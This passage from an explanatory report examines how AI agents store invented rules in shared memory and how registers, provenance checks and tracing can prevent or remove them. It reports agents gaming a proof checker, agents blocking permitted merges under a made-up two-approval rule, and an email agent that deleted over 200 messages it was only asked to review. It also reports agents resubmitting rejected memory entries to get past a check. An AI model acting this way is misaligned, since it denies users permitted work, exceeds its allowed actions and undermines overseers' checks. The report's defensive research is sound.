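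Rerunning the agent without a suspicious entry can show whether it relies on that entry. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a similar method for planted memories, which replays an agent's past behaviour to rank the entries most likely to have caused it. The method needs a log of which memories the agent retrieved and a clear sign that something went wrong. It is less effective when many bad entries reinforce one another, since removing one leaves the others in place. The same problem could arise with the two-approval rule if several sessions had each recorded it in different words. A replay also can't show whether the rule was ever agreed, because an agent should rely on an agreed rule too.

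The manager could also ask a copy of the agent with no notes to guess how many approvals the company requires. If the copy answers "two", the original agent may have written down what it expects of software companies in general. This would be weak evidence, because many real companies do have ordinary rules, and nobody seems to have tested the method. The company would still have to search its records.

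### Agents checking one another

Other agents could do some of this checking while the group works. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on mathematical proofs under instructions that forbade cheating. One agent found a way to get worthless proofs past the automatic checker. Because the system added accepted proofs to a shared library, other agents learned the trick, and it spread through the group in about 27 minutes.

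Kumari reports that about 14% of the agents used the trick, some of them after working honestly at first. About 24% warned colleagues, filed bug reports and proposed better checks, though nobody had told them to. The remaining 62% never noticed. Agents that noticed could report the cheating but couldn't remove a false proof or penalise anyone, and nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in.

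The study is about agents breaking a real rule, and it only partly supports peer checks on invented ones. A suspicious agent could test a proof, and at least one did. An agent can't test "team policy: two approvals" this way, because the wording contains nothing to run. The agent would need access to the enactment record and a reason to look.

According to Kumari, some of the agents that cheated had started out honest, but after seeing the system accept worthless proofs, they appear to have begun treating its automatic checks, rather than their instructions, as the real rules. An agent in that position would judge a colleague's claim about policy poorly, because it would compare the claim with what the system lets through. In the software company, the agents themselves block any change that has only one approval, so that comparison would confirm the invented rule.

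## How to keep invented rules out of memory and remove them

The manager at the software company has searched the records and found no decision to require two approvals for all changes. The manager did find a real rule, in a message from March, that requires two approvals only for changes to the payment code. The manager now wants to remove the false rule without losing the real one, and to stop the agents from writing more false rules.

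Software can intervene when an agent writes, stores or acts on an invented rule, and after someone discovers the mistake. The evidence for these measures is uneven. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested some of them on permissions that nobody had granted. These fit the definition of a confabulated norm, but the results also include permissions that had been granted and later withdrawn. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested real policies after their repeal. Most other experiments on repairing agent memory deal with wrong facts, withdrawn documents or entries that researchers corrupted on purpose.

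### Asking for evidence before an agent writes a rule

If the memory software can recognise a line that states a rule for the whole team, it could require the agent to give a reference to the enactment record before saving the line. The software would then open that record and check that it shows an adopted rule with the same scope. An agent without a reference could still save what it observed, such as "two people reviewed this change on 4 March". Nobody seems to have tested exactly this check, but researchers have tried weaker versions.

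The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction to the model. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt that makes the model decide, before drafting a lesson, whether to store anything. The model may store a rule only if an observed result connects an agent's choice to progress or to avoiding a mistake. An unexplained failure doesn't qualify, so the prompt would exclude a policy that an agent had guessed from a rejected merge. However, the required evidence only shows that a practice works, so the model could still store a useful practice as a rule that nobody had adopted.

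Cerruti and colleagues measured the effect of a stricter instruction to record only permissions that an authorised approver granted. In their benchmark, a model called the writer turns the history of a fictional organisation into memory. A second model, the executor, receives only that memory and a request, and decides whether to act. A hidden program tracks who is actually allowed to do what. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing record, which has no authority over permissions, later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copies that category into the permission, so the memory allows a $6,000 order for refreshments that nobody approved.

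Seven models served as writers and two as executors. When memory contained a false permission, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Replacing the faulty memory with a correct one almost eliminated these actions. The table shows how often executors carried out requests when the writers stored permissions as structured records.

| How the writer built the memory | Unauthorised, purchasing | Unauthorised, cybersecurity | Unauthorised, finance | Legitimate, average |
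|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole history at once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 95.9% |
| By updating it after each batch of messages | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 94.5% |
| By updating it, with the strict instruction | 8.5% | 20.4% | 11.8% | 92.2% |
| By updating it, with a full rebuild every three batches | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 96.0% |

The instruction helped considerably in purchasing and finance but nearly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, where it also lowered the share of legitimate requests carried out from 88.4% to 78.7%. Cerruti and colleagues trace false permissions to two errors. Writers treat a statement by someone without authority as a change in permissions, or they fail to store a legitimate change. Strictness should reduce the first error, but it may increase the second if it also causes writers to ignore legitimate withdrawals of permission.

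They also tested a filter that keeps a permission only if every source it cites is valid and comes from someone entitled to grant it. This filter would remove the two-approvals line, which cites nothing. But it would keep a line that cited the March message to support requiring two approvals for all changes, because the message is real and the line misstates only its scope.

Software can also hold new entries back until they pass several checks. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a write starts as a draft that other agents normally can't see. The software then checks the following:

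- whether the writing agent is confident enough, or the source authoritative enough
- whether the entry is current
- whether it conflicts with an existing entry
- whether anyone is retracting something it depends on

The confidence check offers little protection against an invented rule, because the agent supplies the confidence score and may give a rule it made up a high score. The conflict check doesn't help either if memory has no entry on the subject.

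Li and colleagues built 90 test cases around corrupted facts, such as a wrong tool result that makes an order look eligible for a refund. Agents using MemTX succeeded in 76 to 96% of them, depending on the model. MemTX outperformed all eight other methods on four of the five models, but one of them scored slightly higher on GPT-5.5, the strongest model.

### A register that agents can read but not edit

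Rules need a separate place because an agent's ordinary notes change all the time. A rule register is a list that every agent can read and propose additions to, but that only an authorised process can change. The company's entry for its real rule might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Changes to the payment code need two approvals |
| Identifier and version | R-14, version 1 |
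| Status | In force |
| Applies to | All staff and agents, payment code only |
| Source | Engineering manager's message of 12 March 2026, with a link |
| Who may change it | Engineering manager |
| Expiry date | 12 March 2027, unless renewed |

Other entries could have the status "proposed", "rejected", "repealed" or "never adopted". Some of these fields already appear in designs for agent memory. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), for example, describes a design that admits a write only if its classification, owner, scope, purpose and retention period all satisfy the policy in force.

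The company also has to decide how entries get into the register. Cerruti and colleagues tested a design in which the model only extracts what changed in each new batch of messages. Other software adds the change to a log whose entries nobody can edit, and a fixed program works out the current permissions from the log. The model never rewrites the whole list, but it can still misread a message. A small company could avoid that risk by having the manager fill in the fields.

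A register can also protect real rules from disappearing. Cerruti and colleagues cite a case from February 2026 in which an owner told an email agent to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when software shortened its context, and it then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

The status field has no effect unless software enforces it. Shen and colleagues loaded five memory systems with pairs of policies, each made up of a revoked policy and its replacement. In one pair, the revoked policy allowed a deployment after a single review. None of the systems enforced the revocation in every case. Sometimes the system never recorded the revocation, and one system recorded it but didn't show the status to the application. Graphiti returned both policies by default, and mem0 did so only when the researchers turned off its usual filter. Both systems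 ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the text of each policy, so nothing in their prompts showed which one was current.

Shen and colleagues propose a guard that checks each memory entry as an agent reads it and withholds any that has been revoked or that conflicts with a replacement. An invented rule could get past this guard because it may never have been revoked or replaced. With a register, the software can instead treat a rule as binding only if the register lists it as in force.

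### Checking the register before acting

Agents are poor at deciding what to verify. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherited a memory containing several constraints, one of which might no longer apply. When it could check only one, it chose the constraint that mattered in 0.3% of cases. Adding a rule to the prompt raised this to 43.7%. With two checks, the added rule raised it from 10.0% to 99.7%. The study tested outdated constraints rather than invented ones. If software looks up every rule automatically, the agent doesn't have to choose which ones to check.

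Programmers can write such checks in ordinary code or in a policy language such as Rego. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes rules written in Rego, one of which bars outside contractors from health data at night. The software refuses any agent's request that would break that rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes evaluating each intended action together with the steps that led to it. Emergence World uses a simpler check. Its software blocks a tool call if the agent doesn't meet the conditions, whatever the agent claims. Akkil and colleagues explain that an agent that isn't at the town hall can't vote, even if it believes it is there.

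All these checks block actions and only run before an agent acts, so they would miss the two-approvals rule, which makes an agent hold back a merge. The software therefore has to check refusals too. An agent that holds back a merge should have to give the identifier of the rule it is applying. If the register doesn't contain a matching rule, the software can let the merge go ahead or ask a person to decide.

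The false rule could then meet three obstacles:

1. *Writing.* The agent tries to save "team policy: all changes need two approvals". It gives no source, so the software rejects the line and saves only the observation that two people reviewed one change.
2. *Storing.* Suppose the agent words the line as "we always get two approvals" and the software misses it. The line is now in the agent's notes, but the agent can't add it to the register. It can only submit a proposal, which the register lists as "proposed".
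3. *Acting.* Weeks later, the agent reads its note and holds back a routine fix. The software asks for an identifier and the agent gives R-14. The fix doesn't touch the payment code, so the software rejects the refusal and the fix goes out with one approval.

The third check has to look up the particular rule. MemTX has a gate for actions that agents can't undo, but even its strictest setting only requires the store to contain at least one fully checked entry, which can be about something else. In 24 simulated refund episodes, no agent using MemTX made a harmful refund on any of the five models, but these tests used a weaker setting and concerned wrong facts about orders rather than invented rules.

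Even with all three checks, the agent could tell a colleague to wait for a second approval, because the software doesn't check ordinary conversation.

### Learning which institution counts

A register helps only if agents know it is the authoritative source. An agent that joins a new group may hear rules from several sources and have to work out which source the others obey. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early architecture for this problem.

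Their agent arrives in a farming community where one or more chiefs announce which fruit everyone should harvest. Before acting, the agent predicts whether its neighbours would criticise an action and whether each chief would. It weights each chief by how well the chief's announcements match the neighbours' criticism. In a common version of this method, each wrong prediction halves the weight, so a chief that is wrong three times keeps an eighth of its original weight. The agent then avoids actions that the most reliable chief would condemn.

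In the first experiment, the only chief told everyone to harvest apples, but the neighbours harvested something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. The agent with the module still picked apples when it had one neighbour but almost stopped when it had five, while an agent without the module kept picking many. In the second experiment, there were several chiefs and the neighbours followed one of them. The agent with the module followed that chief in at least 90% of its harvests, and the agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit. Sarkar and colleagues repeated each trial only three times, and the neighbours followed a fixed script.

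Later benchmarks cover parts of the problem. NormGym tests norm inference, and the benchmark by Cerruti and colleagues tests memory for permissions.

The module would probably not help the software company, because it learns which rules a group enforces, and after six months the group enforces the two-approval rule. It might be useful earlier, when only one agent believes in an invented review board and everyone else ignores it.

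### Why deleting one entry can fail

To remove the rule, the manager has to find the entry, trace its copies and the summaries based on it, retract them, notify the agents that read them, and test whether behaviour changes. Deleting the original line is only a small part of this work.

Some copies of a rule are invisible to the agent's user. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that mem0 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table, and that backups keep everything. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), when a user removes a fact from the saved memories in Microsoft's Copilot, it can also remain in the chat history. If an agent later reads that history, it can save the rule again.

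Copies of an invented rule may also be worded differently. *MemCut* (2026) examined whether someone could still recover deleted facts from the rest of an agent's memory. Facts that depended on a chain of relationships were the easiest to recover in 12 of 16 set-ups. The entries in these chains named the right people and firms but shared little wording with the deletion request. In the same way, a search for "two approvals" could miss a note that one reviewer always signs off after another.

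Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, measured how much contamination remains after an ordinary deletion. A model built a store of linked claims and summaries from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that had since been retracted. Before any deletion, 32.2% of searches returned material based on the retracted papers. Deleting the claims taken directly from those papers reduced this only to 28.0%, because the remaining contamination was in inferred links and summaries.

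The remedy is to make the model write a receipt for each memory item when it creates the item. The receipt lists sets of source statements, each of which the model marks as enough on its own to support the item. When someone withdraws a source, a simple program keeps an item only if at least one of its sets is still complete.

To check the receipts, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the same model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. About two thirds of the receipts for summaries were wrong, almost always because they kept something that should have been removed. Each receipt listed support for individual sentences, but the program treated each set as support for the whole summary. With a separate receipt for each sentence, 100% of receipts passed the check in one test and 88% in the other. Relying on the original receipts only for items other than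 summaries reduced the share of contaminated searches to below 1%. The two tests involved only 7 and 25 affected summaries.

This check could miss an invented rule because it tests whether the model would write the item again, not whether the sources support it. A model that expects software companies to require two approvals may write the rule again even without the false note, and the rule would then pass the check.

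### Tracing and rerunning

Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they coded, and no work that reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. Wang, Yu and colleagues have since measured both in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026). Their software logs which memories went into each claim, plan, tool call and later memory. It follows these links forward from a faulty entry, keeps anything with independent support, and reruns the steps that affect the answer.

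The test covered 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. The faulty memories were planted, outdated, badly summarised or about another user, and they were identified to the software from the start.

| Method | Tasks repaired | Repaired tasks that failed again | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
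| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Trace the links and rerun affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace the links and rerun nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Tracing repaired far more tasks than deletion did, but over a quarter of the tasks it repaired failed again when the agent received the same request with its repaired memory. Rerunning nearly everything mostly solved this, at about four times the cost.

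The experiment provides little evidence about removing copies, which matters most for a rule that has spread. The software classified 141 of the 143 memories derived from faulty ones as independently supported, and it removed none of the 143. It keeps any entry that has at least one unaffected source. A summary stating that changes need tests and two approvals could therefore survive even if only the part about tests is true.

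Tracing also depends on complete logs. *MemShift* (2026) points out that a list of what a model read before writing an entry only approximates what the entry depends on. An agent may also fail to declare its sources. In the study by Li and colleagues, MemTX and all eight rival methods failed every case in which agents copied private content into a shared summary without naming its source.

A careless clean-up could delete the real payment-code rule along with the false one, because the two share nearly all their words. *TRACE* (2026), a system for teams of agents, treats each proposed removal as a hypothesis and checks it against the original observations. Sharing a topic is not enough for one entry to invalidate another.

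### Making a correction last

Even if the manager deletes every copy, an agent can write the rule again. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) argues that a memory system needs a "retracted" status in addition to "present" and "absent". An agent should then leave out the retracted rule when asked which rules apply, but be able to find it when asked what has changed. On one test of this kind, the memory systems Mem0 and Memory-R1 gave confabulated answers about 90% of the time. The company's register could list the false rule as "never adopted", and the software could check that entry whenever an agent tries to save something similar.

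A correction in ordinary notes is much less secure. The next summary can shorten "The two-approval rule was never adopted" to "two-approval rule". New messages can also bring the error back. At the software company, staff who still believe in the rule will keep mentioning it to the agents. In a single run of the purchasing cases, Cerruti and colleagues found that executors carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests if the software rebuilt the memory after the last misleading message. They carried out 48.1% if two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

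Agents can also get past a check by retrying. MemTX rejects an outdated entry that arrives after a newer one. In one group of tests, agents resubmitted the rejected entry in a new transaction, where MemTX no longer detected that it was late. The protection then failed completely on three of the five models.

The manager therefore has to notify people as well as agents. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a formal study of the ethics of assertions, describes a speaker who honestly states something, later stops believing it, and lets the listener go on believing it. The speaker can retract the statement by telling that listener it was wrong. Correcting one's own notes doesn't retract the statement. The software needs a log of which agents read or received the false rule, and each of those agents has to pass the correction on to anyone it told.

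The manager can then test whether the correction worked. *Decision Context* (2026) recommends checking whether a memory changes what an agent does, not only whether the agent retrieves the right text. The manager could give a fresh session a routine change and a change to the payment code, each with one approval. The agent should merge the first and still hold the second. Repeating both tests after the next round of consolidation would show whether the correction had survived. *Decision Context* also finds that agents comply more with memories worded as directives, so "merge routine changes after one approval" may work better than a note about what the team never decided.

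### What the checks cost

Every check takes time and computation. MemTX used up to 14% more tokens than the other methods on three of the five models. In the study by Cerruti and colleagues, rebuilding memory every three batches required up to three times as much input for the writer.

Agents may use fewer tokens by rereading the current records each time than by repairing their memory. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the two methods using hospital medication records and two small models. On short records from patients held back for the final test, repairing only the affected entries used about four times as many tokens overall as rereading. On records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models cut their notes short. Rereading only the permitted sources used the fewest tokens at every length. The study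 tested medical facts rather than company rules, but a company's list of rules is probably short too, so its agents could load the whole register at the start of each task.

Caution about memory can also make agents escalate decisions unnecessarily when the memory is correct. When Kwon labelled correct memories "unverified" in the access-control task, Claude Haiku 4.5 escalated 74% of the decisions it should have made itself, while Qwen 2.5 72B escalated none. A company that demands proof for every rule could see its agents' reactions vary as widely.

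Useful customs are especially likely to fail a strict check, because they have no enactment record. The coding agents' tie-break by task number, for example, would have failed. A register could include a status for customs that agents may follow but not enforce. An agent could then use the tie-break while nobody objected, but couldn't hold back a colleague's work to enforce it.

### Who may amend the register

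A mistake in the register does more damage than one in an agent's notes, because every agent reads the register and the software enforces its entries. The residents of Emergence World, for example, relied on the town hall's false record about Lux. Linking each entry to its source lets someone catch such errors. Expiry dates limit how long a wrong rule can last, but they can also end a necessary one without anyone noticing. For the payment-code rule, it would be safer for the software to warn the manager and keep enforcing the rule until someone decides whether to renew it.

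Agents should be able to propose rules but not approve their own proposals, since an agent that has confabulated a decision would also confirm it. Requiring a person's approval prevents this, but new rules then have to wait for that person. It also fails if the software accepts too many people as authorities. MemTX gives user input enough authority to skip the confidence check, which is reasonable for a customer's address but would let any employee's half-remembered policy through at that stage. Authority over a rule has to depend on its subject, so that the engineering manager can change R-14 but a colleague in sales can't.

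The register also needs to name who takes over the power to amend the rules. If the manager leaves and it names nobody else, nobody at the company will have the authority to change them, much as in a town where an amendment needs seven votes and only three voters survive.
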